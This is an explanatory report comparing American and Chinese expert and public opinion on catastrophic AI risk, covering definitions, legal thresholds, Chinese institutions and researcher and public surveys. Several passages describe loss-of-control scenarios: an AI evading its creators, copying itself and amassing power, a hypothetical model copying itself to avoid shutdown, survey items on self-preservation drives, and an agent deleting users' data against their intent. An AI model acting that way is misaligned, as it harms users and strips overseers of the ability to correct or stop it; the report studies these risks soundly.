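# American and Chinese experts' views of catastrophic AI risk: where they agree and differ

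## What is being compared, and whose views count?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will cause harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. The United States and China lead the world in developing AI. In 2022, 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26 percent from China, according to Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from both countries and found that both included worries about very capable AI, sudden jumps in ability, and systems that escape human control.

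The two countries' responses to these worries look less alike. By December 2025, twelve companies worldwide had published a frontier safety policy, a document that commits a developer to specific precautions once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twelve included none of the three Chinese companies that had promised a policy at a 2024 summit in Seoul, though eight of the summit's twenty signatories had broken that promise. This difference may not mean that Chinese experts worry less, because "catastrophic risk" covers events of very different sizes and "Chinese experts" covers people with very different jobs.

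### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass death or damage in the billions of dollars, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered virus that killed a hundred thousand people would be a catastrophe but not an existential disaster. If AI systems came to run every government and army and people could never regain control, that would be an existential disaster even if everyone were still alive. Someone can consistently fear such a virus and think talk of extinction is absurd.

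Two further terms, misuse and loss of control, describe how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example when a criminal gang has a model write the code that shuts down a hospital network. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the severe form that Zhang and colleagues describe, an AI evades its creators, gathers resources on its own, copies itself and amasses power.

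A much milder version of this has already appeared in China. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer on its own), spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete a user's emails or a company's core production data. Zhang and colleagues consider this a real but limited case of an AI acting against its user's intent, and far from catastrophic. That seems right, since a user whose emails are deleted can still switch the agent off.

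Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single system could, for example, stand in for a competent accountant, programmer or translator. Definitions vary, and in 2024 a bipartisan group of four US senators asked congressional committees to produce a better one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. It might prove theorems that no mathematician could and plan military campaigns better than any general staff. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has suggested that such a system might see humans as humans see ants.

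Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A model finds a better training method, engineers use it to train a successor, and the successor finds an even better method. If each round is faster than the last, the result could be an intelligence explosion (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), a very fast rise in AI ability. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. But the terms AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement describe abilities, and an expert may expect all three within a decade without expecting any harm.

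### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Legislators and disaster planners have had to put numbers on the word. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which usually goes by its bill number, SB 53, obliges large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under the act a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's summary, lists the routes that count:

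- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

So the Californian definition takes in both misuse and loss of control.

Zhang and colleagues argue that China already plans for catastrophes of about this size. They expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say fits both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, also grouped AI with natural disasters in February 2025, when they listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in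 the National Emergency Response Plan.

The Chinese and Californian thresholds match only loosely. China's State Council revised its disaster-relief plan in February 2024 and kept four levels of response. An earlier edition, *国家自然灾害救助应急预案* (the National Natural Disaster Relief Emergency Plan), reserves the top level for disasters that kill 200 people or more in one province or meet one of several other tests. It contains no monetary figure. Local governments set much lower thresholds. A table from the Baotou Municipal Government's *自然灾害救助响应启动条件* (conditions for starting disaster relief) puts the northern city's top level at 20 deaths. Shaanxi province activated its own top-level response in July 2024 after rainstorms had killed at least 20 people, according to CGTN's *Top-level emergency response activated for disaster relief in NW China* (2024). The Californian figure has also changed. An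 analysis for the California State Assembly of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives it as 100 people.

| Threshold | People | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 as enacted | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in damage |
| California State Assembly, earlier draft of SB 53 | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in damage |
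| *国家自然灾害救助应急预案*, earlier edition, top level | 200 or more killed | 1 million people moved or in need of emergency relief; 200,000 rooms destroyed or badly damaged |
| Baotou Municipal Government, top level | 20 or more killed | 100,000 people moved or in need of emergency relief; 10,000 rooms destroyed or badly damaged |

If the 2024 revision kept anything like the older national figures, an AI accident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 and fall at the third of Beijing's four levels. An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the Californian test but none of the Chinese death thresholds. The Chinese levels determine who takes charge of relief after a disaster, while SB 53 concerns a risk that a developer has to manage beforehand. Even so, the gravest category in both countries starts somewhere between dozens and a few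 hundred deaths.

Human extinction would mean more than a hundred million times as many deaths as the minimum that meets the Californian test. An official in either country can therefore take "catastrophic" AI risk seriously without having an opinion on existential risk.

### Four groups of experts

Each country has many thousands of working AI researchers, the people who write the papers and train the models. Most never comment publicly on catastrophic AI risk, so finding out what they think requires a survey.

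Senior scientists who advise governments are a much smaller group. Its Chinese members include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montréal have a similar role in the West.

Company leaders know more than outsiders about what their laboratories have built, but they also need investors, customers and tolerant regulators. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, spoke to a Senate committee about existential risk in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, met both President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025. Audiences like these affect what people say in public in both countries.

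Officials make the decisions but mostly rely on others to understand the technology. In April 2025, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. US Representative Don Beyer has argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity is too high to ignore.

Writers on the subject often treat these groups as one. Wasil and Durgin, for example, give seven Chinese quotations on safety, four from scholars and three from a single standards document. Of their five quotations on the American side, three come from members of Congress, one from Amodei and one from Bengio, who works in Canada. Comparing the two lists therefore largely means comparing Chinese scholars with American legislators. Wasil and Durgin say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive, and they looked only for statements that acknowledge extreme risk, so their collection can show that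 such views exist in both countries but not how common they are.

State documents need especially careful reading as evidence of what researchers believe, because committees draft them, ministries bargain over them, and they have purposes of their own. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judge that Beijing probably backs the country's new AI safety network mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. They also observe that academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China. An expression of concern in an official text may therefore come from a few well-placed professors, and its absence may only mean that professors argued for one and lost.

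Changes in official rules are poor evidence of changes in expert opinion. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee circulated draft requirements for generative AI that told companies to watch for models able to copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The standard that followed in April 2025 lists 31 risks, chiefly to do with content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, and Zhang and colleagues now propose adding tests for dangerous abilities to it. This change doesn't show that Chinese researchers stopped worrying about self-copying models in those fourteen months, just as California's lowering of its threshold from 100 people to 50 doesn't show that American researchers had become more worried. California's law and the White House's December 2025 order against state AI rules of this sort can hardly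 both reflect the opinion of American scientists.

A famous scientist's opinion is weak evidence of what the field thinks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI might end humanity, while LeCun has dismissed the idea, so quoting only one of them can make the field seem to agree with him. Open letters have a related weakness. If one in twenty researchers in a field of ten thousand were gravely worried, a letter could still draw five hundred signatures and look just like one from a field where nearly everyone was worried. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Members of that group have since gained prominent platforms, which are much better evidence of influence with the government than of agreement among colleagues.

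### A guide to the Chinese bodies

English-language coverage does not always make clear which Chinese organisations in this debate can punish companies and which can only publish reports.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, and its rules bind. Under measures it issued in 2023, companies whose public AI services could sway opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The test includes whether the model upholds "core socialist values".
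- TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. With CNCERT it publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's official guide to AI risks, which is not binding.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the network that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It dates from February 2025 and joins universities, state-backed research centres and groups under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, and they could not pin down its exact relation to the government. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, so a statement from CnAISDA already blends scientists with an ex-official.
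- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a nonprofit research institute and a member of CnAISDA. It does test models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released a risk-management framework for developers with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk.
- Concordia AI, a social enterprise, worked with the laboratory on that framework and has no official authority. It also reports on the Chinese scene, and found in one survey that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Much of what English readers know about Chinese AI safety passes through Concordia, and it is worth remembering that the organisation is itself trying to get the subject taken more seriously.
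- *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the theoretical journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee. It carries leaders' speeches and articles by officials and approved scholars. An article there is good evidence of what the leadership will put its name to, and poor evidence of what anyone in a laboratory thinks.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Comparing Chinese officials with American scientists will show a gap even if the two countries' scientists agree completely. If a difference between American and Chinese experts remains after accounting for who is speaking, there are three main ways to explain it.

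The experts may disagree about facts, such as how likely a loss of control is, how soon AGI will arrive, or whether present training methods can keep a very capable system obedient. If so, shared evidence should narrow the gap. For example, if teams in Shanghai and Berkeley run the same test on the same model, and it copies itself to another machine to avoid being shut down, their estimates should move closer together. Researchers who read the same papers should also already differ less than those who do not. But people who distrust each other's laboratories may see the same result and keep their original estimates. A gap that outlasts one experiment therefore does not rule out factual disagreement as the explanation, though a gap that outlasts many would count heavily against it.

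Experts may also seem to disagree because they mean different things by the same words. The Chinese *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and TC260's 2024 requirements used it to cover both self-copying models and politically forbidden content. An American who reads "AI safety" in a translation may picture something much narrower. Careful translation should help settle such differences, as evidence helps settle factual disputes. Experts' answers should be closer when a questioner describes an event ("people can no longer switch the system off") instead of only naming it.

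The remaining possibility is that the experts agree on the danger but have different priorities. Two people could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent but disagree about whether to slow development, because one is more concerned with lifting their country out of poverty, or with a rival that will not slow down. If so, the two groups should give similar risk estimates but favor different policies, and their policy views should change with the economy or the rivalry while their risk estimates stay the same. Singer and colleagues describe China's leaders in roughly this way, as having signalled concern about AI safety while giving immediate priority to growth through innovation. The same may not be true of Chinese researchers.

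The explanations can all be partly true, and a difference in priorities can look like a difference over facts. A scientist whose funding depends on rapid development has a reason to call the risk small in public, whatever he privately believes, and so does a company founder who is about to meet the premier. A scientist whose reputation rests on warnings has a reason to call it large. New evidence would do little to settle disagreements that come from these pressures. If experts give different estimates anonymously than under their own names, their public statements are a poor guide to what they believe about the risk.

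## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth wave of the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads from Berkeley, California, has run the series since 2016. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will match human abilities, and how well or badly that will turn out. They work in many countries, so the results describe the field as a whole and only indirectly describe American or Chinese researchers.

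### Forecasts of human-level AI

Respondents in all four waves estimate when there will be a 50 percent chance of reaching "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than the usual sense of AGI because it covers every task and includes cost. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports the combined answers in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026).

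| Wave | Respondents | Year in which the chance reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The biggest drop came between 2022 and 2023, and the obvious possible cause is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Changes in wording can't explain the drop, since almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But the organisers recruited more widely from 2023, so some of the drop may come from asking different people. In 2016 and 2022 they had invited only recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

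*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 wave, reported that Asian researchers expected human-level machines much sooner than North American researchers did. This result is now mostly of historical interest because it came from 352 people, years before the language models that shape today's forecasts, and "Asia" includes Japan, South Korea and India as well as China.

Forecasts like these also depend heavily on the question. In 2024 the organisers asked other respondents when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the 50 percent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 the two dates were 2116 and 2047. The dates ought to be close, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why they are so far apart,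 though differences in definition and phrasing may explain part of the gap. If a change of wording can move the forecast by half a century, a ten-year difference between two countries' researchers could easily come from how each group understood the question.

The 2024 wave is the most recent, but its results came out in September 2026, more than eighteen months after people had answered. In December 2024 the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. About 10 percent (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. The organisers think the sample has too few people from the companies building the most capable models, because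 those companies publish less and less at these venues.

With a response rate of 10 percent, the people who replied may be the ones who care most about the subject. For the 2023 wave, the organisers compared participation across groups and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could only compare observable differences, such as background, so the check can't fully rule out that worried people were likelier to answer.

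### Forecasts of extinction

In the most quoted question in the series, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This covers only existential risk, so a smaller catastrophe would not count. The question sets no deadline, and each estimate includes both disasters caused by an AI that escapes control and those caused by a person misusing AI.

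*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 wave of a survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. In the 2024 wave, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

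The median doubled in one year, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a smaller change of opinion. People tend to answer questions like this in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few change their minds. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If two in a hundred had answered a little lower, the pooled median would have been below 10. In the same pooled answers, 26 percent put the chance at 25 percent or more, which is a better measure of how many are gravely worried.

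Who is asked matters at least as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event with a slightly altered version of the same question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure. The paper's explanations include the self-selected audience, the different group of people, the altered question, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

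Respondents in 2024 were more concerned about other harms. Portfolio lists the share who thought various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern:

- 83 percent for AI that makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes;
- 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion;
- between 69 and 72 percent for dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and for growing inequality;
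- 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43 percent for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

More researchers in this sample worried about misuse than about loss of control, but more than two in five worried about loss of control.

Respondents agreed much less about what to do. When asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace grew from 5 to 9 percent in a year. Most respondents, 72 percent, wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Any disagreement between American and Chinese scientists about slowing down would be over a question that already divides the field almost evenly.

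### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

The public mostly heard one number from the 2023 results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Such headlines omit that the question also asked about "disempowerment," and they present the median opinion of a divided group as something like a measurement.

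Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, raised the more basic objection that the AI Impacts questions presuppose existential danger. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the same survey because an organisation focused on existential risk runs it, and because they think asking researchers for probabilities treats them as oracles and hides how uncertain they are.

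Grace has defended the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks people underrate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings, and she acknowledges that a terse write-up of the 2022 wave may have contributed to them.

Dietterich's objection is only partly right about the extinction question. Respondents who think the idea is absurd can answer zero, but someone who has never thought about AI causing extinction may well write 5 percent because zero seems arrogant and 5 seems small. In 2024, the three versions of the question gave almost the same mean as the general version alone (18.2 against 18.3 percent), so the wording mattered little. That doesn't answer his objection, since all three versions can share the same assumption. The ranking of concerns counts somewhat against him. If the questionnaire had steered people strongly towards catastrophe, the AI-catastrophe scenarios should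 have ranked closer to misinformation.

### What researchers name unprompted

Asking people what worries them without suggesting an answer is a cleaner test. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London did this in June and July 2024. They found 165,226 authors in 43,325 AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. Their analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited, and 77 percent of these worked at universities or research organisations.

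O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worry was malicious use by criminals or other members of the public (10.6 percent), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's emphasis on long-term, speculative risks.

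The 3 percent figure is a fair measure of how many researchers put extinction first, but a poor measure of how many take it seriously. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and is certain that AI will spread misinformation can reasonably name misinformation. Some answers in other categories also concern the same danger. Alignment and control, or keeping AI in line with human interests, accounted for 4 percent of answers, worries about superintelligent or sentient systems for 2 percent, and human disempowerment for 1 percent. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10.4 percent of answers, about the same as malicious use. The figure does lend some support to Dietterich, since few researchers bring up extinction on their own.

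The same survey helps explain why the field is so split, because respondents' main worries seem to depend partly on what they expect the technology to become. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent against 1 percent), while those who did not were much more likely to name hype (10 percent against 2 percent). The questionnaire did not define AGI, so some of this difference may come from respondents understanding the term differently.

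About 87 percent of the researchers also thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, while 9 percent thought the risks are greater. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and two co-authors, which classed 40.9 percent of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Optimism about AI in an American or Chinese expert's speech or interview is therefore weak evidence that the expert dismisses the risk of catastrophe.

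### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find the beliefs behind these disagreements. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. About ten (9 percent) were AI safety researchers, most of whom came through a fellowship in Cambridge, England.

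He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements relate most directly to catastrophe. The last three columns show each group's average answer.

| Statement, in short | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
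| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The percentages in the top two rows, 77 and 43, add up to more than 100, so at least one respondent in five must have agreed with both statements. It is coherent, and probably common, to think that the risk deserves attention but gets too much of it. A survey with only one of the two statements would make someone with this view look like either a worrier or a sceptic.

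Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off, and they wanted AGI sooner. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and they wanted to give priority to safety research and precaution. On loss of control, the clearest disagreement was about whether people can turn AIs off. Supporters of building AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, while people who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8.

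The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it achieve the goal. Field concludes that better explanation of basic concepts should come first. But people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come before the knowledge. If reading does produce concern, researchers in two countries could differ in how worried they are because one country's courses and conferences cover the subject more.

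Field also told respondents that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is closer to superintelligence than to the broad human-level ability many people have in mind. Some of the 42 percent who said AGI is too far away to worry about might have answered differently about a system that matched an ordinary professional.

### Recursive self-improvement

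Surveys are better at counting how many people hold an opinion than at finding out why. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion requires that it eventually continue without any help from people.

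Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants gave the reason that it would make every other risk worse, and in 17, that AI would improve faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, for example that computing power would run short or that AI would remain poor at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

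Field and colleagues found a sharp divide between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the consequences. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One of them said raising such ideas in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers thought academics were out of touch with the speed of progress, while sceptics said companies need to impress investors.

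These results can't show how common any view is. The team invited 182 people and found many of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement or by asking participants to recommend others, so people who had already thought hard about the subject were bound to dominate. Field also sorted the interview themes alone, with an AI model classifying some of the answers, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

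A small poll suggests opinion has moved since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on a Romanian technology site, reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 26.2 percent thought AI systems already improve themselves recursively, and another 21.4 percent expected this within two years. Nearly two-thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, close to the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in the much larger AI Impacts survey. The poll followed a summer of alarming news about AI agents. With only 103 respondents, each figure could easily be off by several points.

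### What the surveys reveal about China

Field and colleagues briefly discuss opinion in China, in a passage they call speculative. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One of them, a professor from China, had raised the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and found that "people don't think it's possible... they think it's years ahead". The professor added that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to use AI to make money.

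This is thin evidence, because people who reply to posts on Weibo are mostly not AI researchers. The two reactions that the professor mentions are also quite different, since someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is years away may take it very seriously. The professor was not a sceptic, and predicted elsewhere in the interviews that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means" and that researchers would become irrelevant.

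Participants with a European perspective, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, described similar scepticism at home and contrasted it with Silicon Valley. Together with the split between companies and universities, this suggests that people in and around a few American companies may be the unusual group. If so, anyone comparing those companies with Chinese universities would mistake a difference between workplaces for a difference between countries. The reported scepticism also contrasts with the 2016 result, in which Asian researchers expected human-level machines sooner than North Americans did. Either opinion has shifted considerably since then, or the two sources describe different groups of people. Neither source is a sound basis for a claim about what Chinese researchers believe today.

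Of these surveys, the one by O'Donovan and colleagues comes closest to allowing a comparison between the United States and China. Among the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they work, 25 percent were in the United States and 8 percent in China, or roughly 940 and 300 people. But the paper gives only global results on worries about AI. The only national comparison it mentions, between researchers in Britain and the rest, found no substantial differences. The team offered the questionnaire only in English and sampled researchers who had published in English, so the respondents in China probably have more contact with Western debates than their colleagues there do.

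American opinion is easier to measure. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a 2025 report on the United States. Portfolio reports that 56 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults.

None of these surveys was designed to sample researchers in China, and none is an adequate guide to opinion there. Even if O'Donovan and colleagues reported the answers of their 300 Chinese respondents separately, the numbers would be small. If those respondents named existential risk as often as everyone else did, about ten would have named it, and a handful more or fewer would make researchers in China look much more or much less worried than those in the United States.

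## Can survey answers from the two countries be compared?

No sound survey of AI researchers in China exists, so writers who want to know how worried the Chinese are about AI often use polls of students and the general public instead. The most useful one for a comparison with the United States appears in *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Corvino and Li took most of their questions from Western polls, especially one by the research group Rethink Priorities, and translated them into Chinese.

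### The Tsinghua and Peking University survey

Between 18 and 20 April 2024, 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities, answered nine questions. Corvino and Li recruited them on "Treehole" (树洞), online platforms that only current students of each university can open. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. About 60 percent were men, which matches the researchers' estimate for the two universities, though neither university publishes a figure.

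Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 percent disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But 60.7 percent rejected the statement that AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and only 25.7 percent accepted it. So at least two in five students believed that AI will do more good than harm but won't develop safely without that cooperation.

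A student can hold all three views without contradiction. She may expect AI to cure diseases and raise incomes, and so to do more good than harm. She may also think that two governments racing each other would skip tests and let serious accidents happen, so that safety depends on an agreement between them. She can still rank AI last as a cause of extinction, because those accidents wouldn't have to wipe out humanity. She could even rank it last while thinking it quite likely to cause extinction, if she thought the other causes, such as nuclear war, were more likely still. When the students ranked the risks of AI alone, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

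Corvino and Li compare their results with American polls of the general public, mostly from 2023.

| Subject | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 55–82% for |
| Worry about AI in daily life | 49% unworried | 72% unworried |
| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% agree | 67% call it at least moderately likely |
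| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree | 44% call extinction very or somewhat likely |

The students look much less worried in the bottom row and more worried in the third, the one where Corvino and Li used the exact wording of the American question. AI also came last when Rethink Priorities asked American adults to rank a similar list of extinction threats.

Some of the other gaps may come from the questions and answer options. On intelligence, the Americans could choose "moderately likely", while 17.5 percent of the students were neutral or uncertain. If those students had picked the moderate option instead, the Chinese figure would have been 67.5 percent, almost the same as the American one. On the threat to humanity, Corvino and Li asked the students how worried they were, but compared their answers with an American figure for how likely extinction is. Rethink Priorities got lower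 American estimates when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years.

The gap in support for a pause is harder to attribute to differences between the surveys. Support among Americans varied by up to ten points between polls that described the proposal differently, but even the lowest American figure is 16 points above the students'. A Chinese poll by Yi Zeng's Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing found even less support. In that poll, 27 percent favored pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models that serve the public. The students also answered about a year after the open letter that proposed the pause, when the idea was less fresh.

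### What the public polls show

Asking people in both countries the same questions at the same time avoids several of these problems. The consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran such a survey in late 2024 and early 2025, of at least 1,000 adults in each of 47 countries. The Chinese figures come from KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the American figures from KPMG's companion summary for the United States.

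| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 10% | 45% |
| Are concerned about negative outcomes | 67% | 75% |
| Have experienced or seen negative outcomes | 51% | 39% |
| Are willing to trust AI | 68% | 41% |
| Think current safeguards are sufficient | 69% | 29% |
| Believe AI regulation is required | 63% | 72% |

The two publics are only 8 points apart on concern but 35 points apart on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. More people in China than in America reported having seen AI go wrong. So Chinese respondents seem to notice the risks, but they expect more benefit from AI and have far more faith in the existing safeguards. An American could quote only the top row to make China look indifferent to danger, and a Chinese official could quote only the second to claim that the two publics nearly agree.

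A 2022 poll by the polling company Ipsos, cited by Corvino and Li, found a similar gap: 78 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. According to Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, the Chinese share rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025, which would put it at about 87 percent. Germany's rose by twelve points and France's by ten. American opinion remains more negative than positive. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 poll in 32 countries, 35 percent of Americans see AI's effect on society today as negative and 10 percent as positive, while most call it mixed. Canada, Australia and Britain are also more nervous than most other countries. The United States may therefore be as unusual as China, but in the opposite direction.

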